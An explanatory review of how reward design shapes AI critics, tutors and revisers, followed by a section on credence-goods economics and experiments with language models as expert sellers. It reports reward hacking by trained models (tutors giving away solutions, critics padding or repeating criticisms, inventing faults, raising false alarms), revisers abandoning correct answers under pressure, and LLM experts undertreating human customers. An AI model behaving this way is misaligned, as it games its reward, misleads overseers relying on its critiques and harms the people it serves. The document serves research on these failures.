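If the developer generates one unaided revision per draft, its score is a constant for that draft, like the draft's own score. Subtracting it changes the measured size of the critic's effect but not which critique gets the highest reward. The first table shows the same pattern across critics: TAISCORE leads outcome gain by 0.67 points in both columns of gains, although its gain is 1.3 times outcome gain's in one column and 1.6 times in the other. Generating a new unaided revision for each critique would add noise without changing the ranking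 on average.

This changes if the judge only picks the better of two texts. Suppose a draft is worth 70 points and an unaided revision 73, and four critiques lead to revisions worth 71, 72, 74 and 76. All four revisions are better than the draft, so a judge that compares them with the draft gives each critique a reward of 1, and the critic learns nothing. A judge that compares them with the unaided revision gives 0 to the first two critiques and 1 to the others. So when the judge is coarse and the reviser is strong, comparing with the unaided revision can improve the training signal as well as the measurement.

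### Handing over the answer

No-critique controls can't detect a critic that solves the task itself and dictates the answer. The critique does cause the improvement, so the critic passes the test, but it may not have identified anything wrong with the draft or even read it.

The reward can favour dictating the answer over diagnosing the fault. Suppose a critic can solve 60% of tasks and the reviser copies whatever answer it gives. Dictating then earns an average reward of 0.60. Suppose the same critic can locate the draft's fault 80% of the time, and the reviser repairs 70% of the faults it locates. Diagnosis earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the critic does better by dictating even though it is better at finding faults than at solving tasks. If the reviser repaired 80% of located faults, diagnosis would earn 0.64, more than dictating, so dictating is less attractive when the reviser is strong.

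A developer who only wants a working program may not mind dictation, but it matters if people use the critique to judge the draft, if the critic will later advise a model that solves tasks better than it does, or if the reviser is supposed to learn. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives evidence on learning. A small model rewrote its failed mathematics solutions using a critique and the right answer, then trained on the rewrites. Withholding the answer lowered its later accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average, and replacing both the critique and the answer with generic feedback lowered it by 1.46. Withholding only the critique lowered it by 5.90 points, to below what ordinary training without feedback achieved, probably because the model learned to state answers without correcting the reasoning behind them.

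The simplest safeguard is to instruct the critic not to supply the answer. CTRL's prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT provide direct solutions", and the critics of Kim and colleagues were told not to rewrite the response. CTRL's reward does not enforce this rule, and a critic can keep to its wording while still supplying the solution. Xie and colleagues print a sample critique of a program meant to count the substrings of a binary string that have at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The draft counted the two groups separately and added the totals, so it counted any substring in both groups twice. The critique mentioned the overlap only vaguely and recommended using nested loops to check every substring and count those that meet the condition. This advice contains no code, but it is a complete method for the task and would serve equally well for almost any wrong draft.

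A developer could run a stricter control than shuffling critiques among unrelated tasks by swapping them among different wrong drafts of the same task. After the swap, a critique that diagnosed one draft's bug would lose most of its value, but one that dictated the solution would keep it.

### Penalising leaks

Another approach is to penalize the critic for giving the answer away. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that rewrites questions before another model answers them. This setting has no draft or critique, but the same problem arises because the rewriter is rewarded when the other model answers correctly, and it could earn that reward by putting the answer in the question.

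Their penalty depends on how much more predictable the right answer becomes. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model: a value of 1 means that the model was certain of every word, and higher values mean more surprise. Let $x$ be the original question, $x'$ the rewritten one and $y^*$ the right answer. The rewriter loses 1 point, as much as a correct answer earns, if

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x')} > 5$$

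For a question about the number of real roots of an equation, the answer, 7, had a perplexity of 35.81. Adding the hint that the answer equals $2^3 - 1$ lowered the perplexity to 2.05, a ratio of 17.5, so the test detected the leak even though the hint didn't contain the digit 7. An easy question doesn't trigger the penalty by itself. Rewording "What is 1+1?" gave a ratio of only 1.17 because the answer was already predictable.

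Without the penalty, accuracy on held-out questions rose quickly early in training and later declined. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 81.15% of a set of competition problems with help from the rewriter trained without the penalty, compared with 83.00% with help from the one trained with it. The rewriter had only 4 billion parameters, so its own answers were probably of little use to the larger model.

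A developer could apply the same test to a critic by comparing how predictable the answer is before and after the critique. But a good diagnosis also makes the right answer more predictable. If the only error in a solution is a sign in its last line, pointing it out nearly reveals the answer. A low threshold would therefore penalise some of the most precise critiques, while a high one would miss leaks. In tests with planted leaks, Zhou and colleagues found that a threshold of 4 caught 87% of them and a threshold of 10 caught only half. The method also needs a known, short answer, which a programming task or an essay doesn't have.

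### Tutors rewarded for a student's success

The clearest evidence that an outcome reward can teach a model to give away answers comes from tutoring. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor another model in mathematics. After each conversation, the student model attempted the problem several times with the conversation still in its context, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts. In some versions, the tutor's reward was reduced if judge models found that it had given away the solution or been unhelpful.

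| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

Rewarding success alone tripled both the improvement and the share of conversations that gave away the solution. The largest penalty in the table removed most of these leaks but also reduced the improvement by 15 points. Intermediate penalties had erratic effects. The tutor leaked the solution more often with a penalty of 1.0 (18.4%) than with one of 0.75 (10.6%).

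*StudentSim* (2026) rewards a chess tutor for how much a simulated student's revised move improves on the original mistake. Human raters found the resulting tutor more accurate, better at guidance and more personal than two alternatives. But naming the best move would be an obvious way to earn that reward, and the ratings don't show how often the tutor did so.

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to remove the incentive by changing the test. The student model had to solve a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story, and it could see only its own messages from the conversation. The tutor's messages could therefore help only if the student had written down reasoning that carried over to the new problem. A conversation also received a fixed penalty if the tutor made a factual error or gave away the solution.

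They then trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor with the new test but without that penalty. It gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the tutor trained with the penalty. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Giving away the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. They trained each version only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

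Tutors from other sources that gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14 on this test. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from the student's own attempts, much as a reviser can improve just by trying again.

Only part of this remedy suits a critic. Hiding the critique from the reviser would remove what is being tested, although a developer could check whether the reviser avoids the same fault in a later draft. The penalty for handing over a solution can be used unchanged if a judge can distinguish a solution from a precise diagnosis.

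## Do trained critics report problems that are not there?

In published experiments, critics rewarded for improvement have more often approved wrong drafts than objected to correct ones. But a critic that can't tell whether a draft is correct may receive more reward on average by objecting than by approving, even if many of its objections are false alarms. False alarms became more common when developers gave less weight to the harm of breaking a correct draft or penalised critics for missing faults.

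### When a false alarm pays

Suppose the critic can either approve a draft, which then stays as it is, or flag it, which means telling the reviser that it contains a fault. As before, $p$ is the chance that the draft is correct, $f$ the chance that flagging fixes a wrong draft, and $b$ the chance that it breaks a correct one. The earlier condition for the improvement reward, $(1-p)f > pb$, means that flagging pays when

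$$p < \frac{f}{f+b}$$

With $f = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, the cut-off is 0.60. The critic should flag a draft that it rates 55% likely to be correct, even though the flag will be a false alarm more often than not. This policy is right for improving drafts, because the revisions fix more of them than they break. But it would mislead a person who took each flag to mean that the draft was probably wrong.

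The modified reward in *Critique-RL* is 1 for a repair and 0.2 for a correct draft that stays correct, which moves the cut-off to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.04), or 0.88. If the critic flags a hundred drafts that are each 80% likely to be correct, it fixes 6 of the 20 wrong ones and breaks 16 of the 80 correct ones. The improvement reward falls by 10 in total, but the modified reward rises by 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, so the critic gains by flagging these drafts even though four in five are correct.

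A critic rewarded only for correct verdicts would flag a draft whenever $p$ was below 0.5. The improvement reward has the same cut-off only if $f$ and $b$ are equal. If the reviser breaks correct drafts more easily than it fixes wrong ones, the critic gets the most reward by approving some drafts that are probably wrong by its own estimate.

CTRL's reviser was an extreme case. With a critic trained only by imitation, it fixed about 4% of the wrong programs and broke 38% of the correct ones. If that critic flagged correct and wrong programs equally often, the cut-off was about 0.09, so a flag would have helped on average only if the critic was at least 91% sure of a fault. If it flagged wrong programs more often, the cut-off was even lower. This may be why reinforcement learning helped CTRL mostly by making the reviser break fewer correct programs.

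*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derived the same condition for agents and tested it. Its critic, a small model trained to predict failure, watched an agent work. When failure seemed likely, the critic intervened by undoing the agent's last action or adding a warning, without explaining what was wrong. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the agent Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time on its own. Interventions rescued about 12% of the failing runs and spoiled about 56% of the successful ones, so they should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. In the full test, they helped by up to 2.8 percentage points.

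On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, another agent, MiniMax-M2.1, succeeded 64% of the time on its own but only 35% to 39% with the critic. Yet the critic predicted this agent's failures well, rating a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 90% of the time. The harm came mainly from how badly the agent handled interruptions, so how much harm a given rate of false alarms does, if any, depends heavily on the agent being interrupted.

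### Three rewards on school mathematics

*Critique-RL* compared the final-quality reward, the improvement reward and the modified reward on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The reviser was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had been trained to follow critiques faithfully, and its weights stayed fixed. The critic started from the same base model and was first trained to imitate critiques that had led to correct revisions.

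The first two rewards made the critic overcautious about objecting, while the modified reward made it aggressive. Under each reward, the critic became better at judging either correct drafts or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. This would happen if the cautious critics had mainly learned to approve and the aggressive one had mainly learned to object.

The incentives explain part of this result. A model of this size got about 66% of GSM8K problems right on the first attempt. *Critique-RL* doesn't report $f$ and $b$, but with the values used above, a draft with a 66% chance of being correct falls between the two cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.88. A critic that can't tell correct drafts from wrong ones would then do best by approving every draft under the improvement reward and flagging every draft under the modified one.

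A critic that could tell them apart would do better under either reward. The table shows what three simple policies would earn on 100 drafts, 34 of them wrong, compared with approving every draft.

| Policy | Improvement reward | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everything | −3.0 | +7.6 |
| Flag only the wrong drafts | +10.2 | +10.2 |

The improvement reward therefore didn't favour overcaution. An overcautious critic could have gained 10.2 points by learning to recognise wrong drafts, but it didn't learn this in training. The modified reward gives less incentive to learn it, because a critic that flags everything already earns 7.6 of those points and could gain only 2.6 more from accurate detection.

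One likely reason for the failure to learn is that the reward is only weak evidence of whether any single verdict was right. With the same values, flagging a wrong draft brings no improvement 70% of the time because the reviser fails to fix it, and flagging a correct draft does no harm 80% of the time because the reviser leaves the answer correct. A general habit of approving or objecting is easier to learn because it changes the reward in the same direction on many drafts, whereas telling correct drafts from wrong ones requires the critic to check the mathematics.

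### Adding a reward for the verdict

To fix this, *Critique-RL* trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 for judging a draft correctly and 0 otherwise, and the reviser is not involved. The second stage adds the final-quality reward, keeps the first-stage reward at a lower weight, and penalises the critic for drifting from its first-stage version. The table gives results on MATH, a harder set of problems, with 3-billion-parameter models. The Retroformer and CTRL results come from *Critique-RL*'s own runs of those methods, which reward only the outcome of the revision.

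| Critic's training | Accuracy after revision (%) | Detection accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9 | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| Retroformer | 44.5 | 65.1 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 |
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 |
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 |
| Both stages, with the modified reward in the second | 47.7 | 82.0 |

CTRL trains its critic only on the accuracy of the revision, but the two-stage critic scored higher on that measure. CTRL's training therefore did not produce the best critic under its own reward, which is strong evidence of a failure to learn. Extra training can't account for the whole difference, because the second stage alone also beat CTRL.

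Detecting errors isn't enough by itself. After the first stage, the critic judged drafts much more accurately than CTRL's critic, but its feedback led to slightly worse revisions. Detection also helped with more than avoiding damage to correct drafts. The two-stage critic still led to better revisions than the others when an answer key decided which drafts were wrong and the critic only had to give advice.

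The modified reward did much less harm when the critic also had a verdict reward. The cut-off shows why. If a correct verdict earns an extra $\beta$, flagging pays under the modified reward when

$$(1-p)(f+\beta) > p(0.2b+\beta)$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the weight given in *Critique-RL*'s training details, the cut-off falls from 0.88 to 0.68. Under the improvement reward, it falls from 0.60 to 0.56. The verdict reward moves both cut-offs toward 0.5, where a flag means that the draft is more likely wrong than right.

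With 7-billion-parameter models, the two-stage critic reached 85.2% detection accuracy on MATH, compared with 71.4% for CTRL, and 58.4% of the revisions were correct, versus 53.9% with CTRL. The method can also be used on tasks with no single right answer. For news summaries, the critic predicted the score a separate model would give the draft, and its average error fell from 2.77 to 0.98 points on a ten-point scale.

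Critics trained only on outcomes were especially prone to miss faults on unfamiliar material. *Critique-RL* also tested its 7-billion-parameter critics on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, with a 72-billion-parameter reviser. Only 21.4% of the drafts were correct, and CTRL's critic judged 21.1% of the drafts accurately. Even if all its accurate judgments were of wrong drafts, it failed to flag at least 73% of the wrong ones. The simplest explanation is that it approved nearly everything. The two-stage critic judged 46.6% of the drafts accurately but still failed to flag at least 41% of the wrong ones.

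RefCritic, the mathematics critic from Tang and colleagues, combines the two rewards differently. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict. If it correctly flags a wrong draft, it also earns the share of eight revisions that turn out right, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. It earns nothing for flagging a correct draft, whatever the reviser does next. Flagging therefore pays when

$$p < \frac{1+\lambda f}{2+\lambda f}$$

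With $\lambda = 1$, the cut-off is 0.57 when $f = 0.3$, and it can't exceed two thirds even if the reviser fixes every flagged draft. The cut-off doesn't depend on the probability $b$, because a false alarm lowers the critic's reward by the same amount whether the reviser ignores it or ruins the draft. But under a plain improvement reward, false alarms don't lower the critic's reward when the reviser is good at ignoring them.

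Tang and colleagues trained the critic on the verdict reward alone for 600 steps and then on both rewards for 300. They also continued training a copy on the verdict reward alone, to separate the effect of the second reward from that of longer training. The critic trained on both rewards led to more correct answers than the copy on all three benchmarks: 21.2% against 19.6% on AIME 2025, 23.0% against 21.7% on AIME 2024, and 55.7% against 53.6% on OlympiadBench.

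The trained critic also became better at finding where a solution goes wrong. On ProcessBench, a critic must identify the first faulty step or recognise that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, so a critic that objects to everything scores zero. Training raised the average score from 49.7 to 68.0 for the critic based on Qwen2.5-14B, and from 68.8 to 77.1 for one based on a stronger reasoning model. The Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (word fragments). Much longer critiques therefore need not mean more false alarms.

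### Verdict rewards can favour objections

Many critics approve too many answers at first, so rewarding correct verdicts has to make them object more often. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own steps. After imitation alone, the model recognised 98.8% of its correct answers but only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning for correct answers raised its recognition of wrong answers to 21.2%, and adding a reward for correct verdicts raised it to 42.6%. Accuracy on correct answers fell by about 6%, which means more false alarms, but the model still flagged only 21% of answers when 29% were wrong.

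A critic trained on a one-sided set of examples can learn to report errors that are not there. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model learned to judge competition programs from a pool in which 85% were wrong. When its reward depended only on the verdict, the reward rose during training, but its accuracy on separate test programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it used its tools less. This suggests the model had learned to guess that programs were wrong. RefCritic avoided this imbalance by including at most one correct and one wrong solution per problem in its training data.

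*Beyond the Verdict* instead withholds most of the reward for rejecting a program unless the program fails to compile or the critic supplies a valid input that makes it give the wrong result. A critic can't earn this part of the reward by inventing a fault in a correct program, because no such input exists. This is a much stronger safeguard than asking another model whether the criticism sounds right, but it works only where someone can run the draft and check the result.

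In the same experiments, a penalty for missed faults increased false alarms. *Beyond the Verdict* subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the critic accepted a wrong program. If verdicts earned 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, this penalty would raise the probability of being correct that a program needs for acceptance from 0.50 to 0.60. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. But the share of correct programs that the critic rejected, its false alarm rate, also rose from 23% to 37%.

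### A correct verdict with invented reasons

A critic can be right that a draft is wrong but blame a fault that isn't there. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) identifies this loophole in training a critic for mathematical proofs. The critic listed the faults in a proof and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward depended on how close the score was to an expert's. For a flawed proof, it could invent every fault on its list and still earn full reward by matching the expert's score.

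They therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Experts first rated a set of the critic's analyses, and the second model learned to predict those ratings. The critic's new reward was its original reward multiplied by the second model's rating, so a correct score with worthless reasons earned nothing. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The starting average suggests that most of the analyses were already sound. Because the second model produced both these ratings and the ratings used in the reward, the rise may partly reflect the critic learning to write analyses that this model rates highly.

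Another option is to compare the critic's reported errors directly with expert annotations, as *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) does using a judge model. The critic earns 1 for an exact match, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor match, and nothing if its overall verdict is wrong. A critic that reaches the correct verdict but invents its reasons can therefore lose half the reward.

A critic can more easily reach the right verdict with a flawed critique when it only has to choose between two options. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied models that compare two answers, criticise both and pick the better one. They checked the critiques against those of human reviewers. When the models chose correctly, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models in early 2025. Some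 of these critiques were false, and others raised trivial points while missing the main one. In mathematics, where a correct answer is hard to reach by luck, correct answers with invalid reasoning were rare.

Wang and colleagues then rewarded critiques for resembling the human ones. They first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that the model also makes. This produced the clearest case of a model learning to make too many criticisms. Its reward rose during training while its performance on benchmarks fell.

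Suppose the human made three points. A critique that makes three points, two of which match, has a recall of 67%, while one that makes twelve points and covers all three has a recall of 100%, even though nine of its points match nothing. Extra points never lower recall, so the critic has an incentive to list anything that might match.

The usual correction is to include precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 67% for the first critique and 40% for the second. Wang and colleagues switched to F1, but after longer training the model began to repeat the same criticism many times, presumably because each repetition could count as another match. They then instructed the judge model to check for repetition before measuring the resemblance.

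These models did not receive an improvement reward, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the extra criticisms were false. An improvement reward doesn't count criticisms, so the long list would raise the reward only if it led to a better revision. The result is more relevant to developers who add a bonus for thoroughness so that the critic won't leave out real faults.

Kim and colleagues designed TAISCORE to give credit only to critiques that identify a real weakness, but a judge model decides whether the weakness is real, and such judges can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues asked models to decide whether each of 49 critiques was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human labels 73% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and up to 94% when it could compare them to a human critique. The sample was small and newer models may do better, but the gap suggests that a judge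 needs something to check the critique against.

### How easily revisers abandon a correct answer

How much harm a false alarm does depends on $b$, which training the reviser can change. *ReCrit* measures this by having a model answer each multiple-choice science question twice, with a scripted comment between the two answers. The comment challenges the first answer, supports it or asks for verification. It contains no scientific information, so any change in the answer comes from the model's own reconsideration or from social pressure.

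Qwen3-max, a large model, first answered 51.2% of questions correctly on TRQA, a biology benchmark. After the comment, it abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and fixed 9.5% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell to 48.8%. At these rates, a comment would help only if the answer was less than 41% likely to be correct. On chemistry questions, the model abandoned one of its 132 correct answers, and this cut-off was about 85%. A critic that learned when to object on chemistry questions would therefore object too often on biology ones.

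Asking a model whether it is sure can be enough to make it change a correct answer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) asked several models this about 20 answers that each had got right. Some changed none, but GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, changed four (20%). The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely.

*ReCrit* gives the reviser a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a correct one, −0.1 for staying wrong, and −1 for abandoning a correct answer. Abandoning a correct answer therefore scores 1.6 less than keeping it, while fixing a wrong one scores 1.1 more than staying wrong. This favors protecting correct answers over fixing wrong ones, whereas the modified reward in *Critique-RL* has the opposite bias. *ReCrit* also mixes the tone of the comments during training, so that the reviser can't just learn to change its answer whenever someone objects.

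The table shows the effect of adding one component at a time to a 9-billion-parameter model. The percentages and cut-offs are calculated from averages over three science benchmarks.

| Reviser's training | Wrong answers fixed (%) | Correct answers abandoned (%) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.9 | 0.46 |
| Reward for the final answer | 7.1 | 8.3 | 0.46 |
| Reward for each kind of change | 13.9 | 7.3 | 0.66 |
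| Adjusted weights | 13.5 | 4.7 | 0.74 |
| More weight on the second answer | 15.2 | 3.6 | 0.81 |
| Separate model chooses the final answer | 25.4 | 9.8 | 0.72 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model more likely to change its answer, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, with almost no net benefit. With a reward that distinguished between these kinds of change, the model fixed about twice as many wrong answers and abandoned slightly fewer correct ones. The last component, a separate model that read the candidate answers, reasoned briefly and chose one, fixed many more wrong answers but also discarded more correct ones.

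If the reviser is less likely to break a correct draft, each false alarm does less damage, but the critic has an incentive to raise more of them. The cut-off rises from 0.46 to 0.81, so challenging an answer that is 80% likely to be correct becomes worthwhile. If the reviser never broke a correct draft, an improvement reward would never discourage a false alarm. A developer who trains the critic and the reviser together may therefore get better revisions but less truthful critiques.

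### False alarms in current code reviewers

Recent models raise few false alarms on simple programs even without special training. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to review short Python and Java programs. The models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain the fault and supply a fix. They accepted about 1% of the faulty programs in either case. The extra requests therefore raised the rate of false alarms slightly, although the models were not rewarded for finding faults.

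These rates are far lower than those in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the study that Farrag replicated. In that study, models rejected an average of 60.7% of supposedly correct programs when they had to explain and fix the fault. Farrag's newer models rejected 20.3% under the original scoring. Much of the remaining difference came from errors in the benchmark. Some of its tests never ran, and 79 programs that had passed Farrag's first audit contained real defects. A grader with such errors would count a correct diagnosis as a false alarm and reward the critic for approving a faulty program.

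When the reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, their fixes passed the tests 93% of the time. Such a high $f$ makes flagging attractive. If false alarms broke one correct program in ten, the cut-off would be 0.90. Some of the fixes the reviewers proposed for correct programs did introduce failures, so false alarms caused some harm.

An improvement reward probably discourages some kinds of false alarm more than others. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that models sometimes reject correct programs for violating requirements that nobody stated or for being too slow when speed was not a requirement. They also report nonexistent errors in rounding or in the handling of boundary values. If a reviser "corrects" a boundary that was already right, the program will probably fail its tests, so the reward should discourage that kind of false alarm. But if the reviser adds an unnecessary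 check or speeds up a program that was fast enough, the tests will usually still pass, and the reward then won't discourage the critic from recommending such changes.

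## What happens when the expert who finds the fault also sells the repair?

A critic that recommends a needless check in a working program is like a mechanic who replaces a good part, except that the mechanic makes money on the part. Economists have studied experts in the mechanic's position since 1973, when Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for a service whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, whether it was the right one. If a new engine gets a car running again, the owner still doesn't know whether a can of oil would have fixed it.

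Buyers have some reason to worry. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to have one of seven major operations. The paper also models when an expert gains by cheating and which rules remove that gain.

### Two faults and two treatments

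In the model, a customer's car has either a minor fault or a major one, and the customer doesn't know which. The expert examines the car and always diagnoses the fault correctly. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor fault, while an expensive one fixes either. The customer values a working car the same whichever treatment fixed it, and so notices a problem only when the fault is major and the expert supplies the cheap treatment.

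An expert can undertreat by supplying the cheap treatment for a major fault, overtreat by supplying the expensive one for a minor fault, or overcharge by supplying the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. A liability rule prevents undertreatment by requiring the expert to repair a major fault. Verifiability prevents overcharging because the customer can check which treatment the expert supplied. Some drivers, for example, ask the mechanic for the old part so they can check that it was replaced.

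Suppose verifiability holds but liability doesn't. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2, the expensive one costs 6, a working car is worth 10, and the two faults are equally likely. The expert posts both prices before seeing the car.

| Prices (cheap, expensive) | Expert's margins | What the expert sells | Expert's profit | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8 | 4, 2 | Always the cheap treatment | 4 | −1 |
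| 6, 10 | 4, 4 | The right treatment | 4 | 2 |
| 4, 10 | 2, 4 | Always the expensive treatment | 4 | 0 |

When the cheap treatment is priced at 6 and the expensive one at 8, the expert earns twice as much on the cheap treatment and so sells it to everyone. Half the customers leave with a car that is still broken, and the average customer loses 1. At prices of 4 and 10, the expert sells everyone the expensive treatment. The expert has no reason to lie only when the margins on the two treatments are equal.

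Customers who know the costs can tell from the prices which treatment is more profitable to sell, so an expert gains nothing by setting prices that encourage dishonesty. An expert with no competitors could raise both margins to 6 and customers would still buy honest treatment. Selling everyone the expensive treatment would earn the same expert at most 4 per customer, and selling everyone the cheap one at most 3. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that experts therefore post equal margins and treat customers honestly, provided that customers are alike and stay with the expert who examined them.

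The proof also assumes that an expert who earns the same margin on every treatment will choose the right one, since equal margins remove the reason to lie without giving a reason to be honest. A slight sense of guilt would have the same effect. Without some such assumption, the model also allows outcomes in which customers expect experts with equal margins to mistreat them.

Under liability without verifiability, the expert will always bill for the more expensive treatment. Customers therefore look only at the higher price, and the expert might as well charge one price for everything. With a price of 8, the expert supplies the cheapest treatment that works, spends 4 on average and keeps 4. The expert has no reason to overtreat, because the extra cost would come out of that profit.

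Each kind of fraud therefore has its own requirements:

- Undertreatment requires that customers pay even if the fault remains. If the bill must match the treatment, the cheap treatment must also have the larger margin.
- Overtreatment requires a larger margin on the expensive treatment and a customer who can check what the expert did. If the customer can't check, the expert earns more by doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one.
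- Overcharging requires two different prices and a customer who can't check.

Overtreatment can return even when customers can verify which treatment they received, if some are more likely than others to have a serious fault. A sole expert who can offer several price lists will sell careful diagnosis to customers who probably have minor faults. The expert will sell the others the expensive treatment at a bargain price without a real diagnosis, including some who don't need that treatment.

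Repeat visits can make undertreatment more attractive. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models customers who find it easier to return to the same expert than to search for another. A cheap repair that fails can then lead to a second, more expensive sale. A dishonest expert may both overtreat minor faults and undertreat major ones.

### Students, taxi drivers and dentists

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the theory on 936 students, using the costs and values in the example above. Groups of four sellers and four customers played 16 rounds, and anyone who didn't trade in a round earned 1.6. The experiment covered every combination of liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and customers' ability to recognise sellers from earlier rounds. The table shows the results without competition or recognition. Efficiency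 is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

| Rules | Trade (%) | Efficiency (%) | Undertreatment (%) | Overtreatment (%) | Overcharging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 18 | 53 | 6 | 88 |
| Verifiability | 50 | 16 | 60 | 5 | – |
| Liability | 82 | 84 | – | 2 | 75 |
| Both | 82 | 81 | – | 3 | – |

Liability worked nearly as well as the theory predicts, but verifiability made no difference. Under verifiability, only about 4% of price lists had equal margins. The most common prices were 6 and 8. If the seller is honest, these prices split the gain equally between buyer and seller, with 4 each for a minor fault and 2 each for a major one. But they also make undertreatment profitable (see the first row of the earlier table).

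Even equal margins didn't guarantee honesty. Sellers who posted them overtreated 40% of customers with minor faults, compared with 5% across all price lists, though equal margins were so rare that the 40% figure is based on few cases. A seller who dislikes earning less than the customer has a reason to overtreat. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, but a customer with a minor fault gains 6 from the cheap treatment and only 2 from the expensive one.

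Many sellers were more honest than they had an incentive to be. With no rules, 27% of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Competition lowered prices by about two units and increased trade, but it didn't make liability unnecessary. With competition, efficiency was 34% under verifiability and 92% under liability.

Field experiments have found that experts both do needless work and inflate bills. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent undercover passengers on taxi rides in Athens and varied what the passengers appeared to know. Drivers took those who seemed not to know the route on significantly longer detours, a form of overtreatment. Passengers who seemed not to know the local tariff were about 15 percentage points more likely to receive a manipulated bill. Passengers' apparent income made no difference.

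Experts also charge more when the customer isn't the one paying. *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers* (Riley, 2017) describes a later experiment with 400 taxi rides in Athens, in which drivers were more likely to overcharge if they knew someone else was covering the fare. In computer repair shops, the average repair cost 80% more when the shop knew an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and overcharging for working time, as Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) report in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*.

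*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists in Zurich, and 28% of them recommended treatment. The number of dentists nearby had no significant effect, but dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to recommend needless work. This fits the idea that experts have more to gain from extra work when they have free time.

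### Language models as experts

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, play the expert in a single round of the same game with human customers. The prompt told the model to care only about the expert's payoff. The model supplied the cheap treatment to everyone unless liability prevented it, and charged the higher price whenever the rules allowed. Only 15% to 20% of human experts chose to overcharge. With no rules, 66% of customers approached a human expert, while 44% to 50% approached the model.

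In one condition, Erlei also gave the model data on the choices of 300 human customers and the prices they had seen. Under verifiability, the model then charged 4 and 8 instead of 4 and 7, so it would earn 2 from either treatment. Human customers became much more likely to approach it, as they should if they expect an expert who earns the same either way to be honest. But the model still gave everyone the cheap treatment. Customers gained 1 on average, compared with 1.6 for staying away and 4 from honest treatment.

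*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the exercise over 16 rounds with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, as both expert and customer. The table compares GPT-5.1's undertreatment rates with those of the students in 2011, in markets where experts competed and customers couldn't recognise them.

| Expert | No rules (%) | Verifiability (%) |
|---|---|---|
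| Students | 73 | 53 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8 | 100 |
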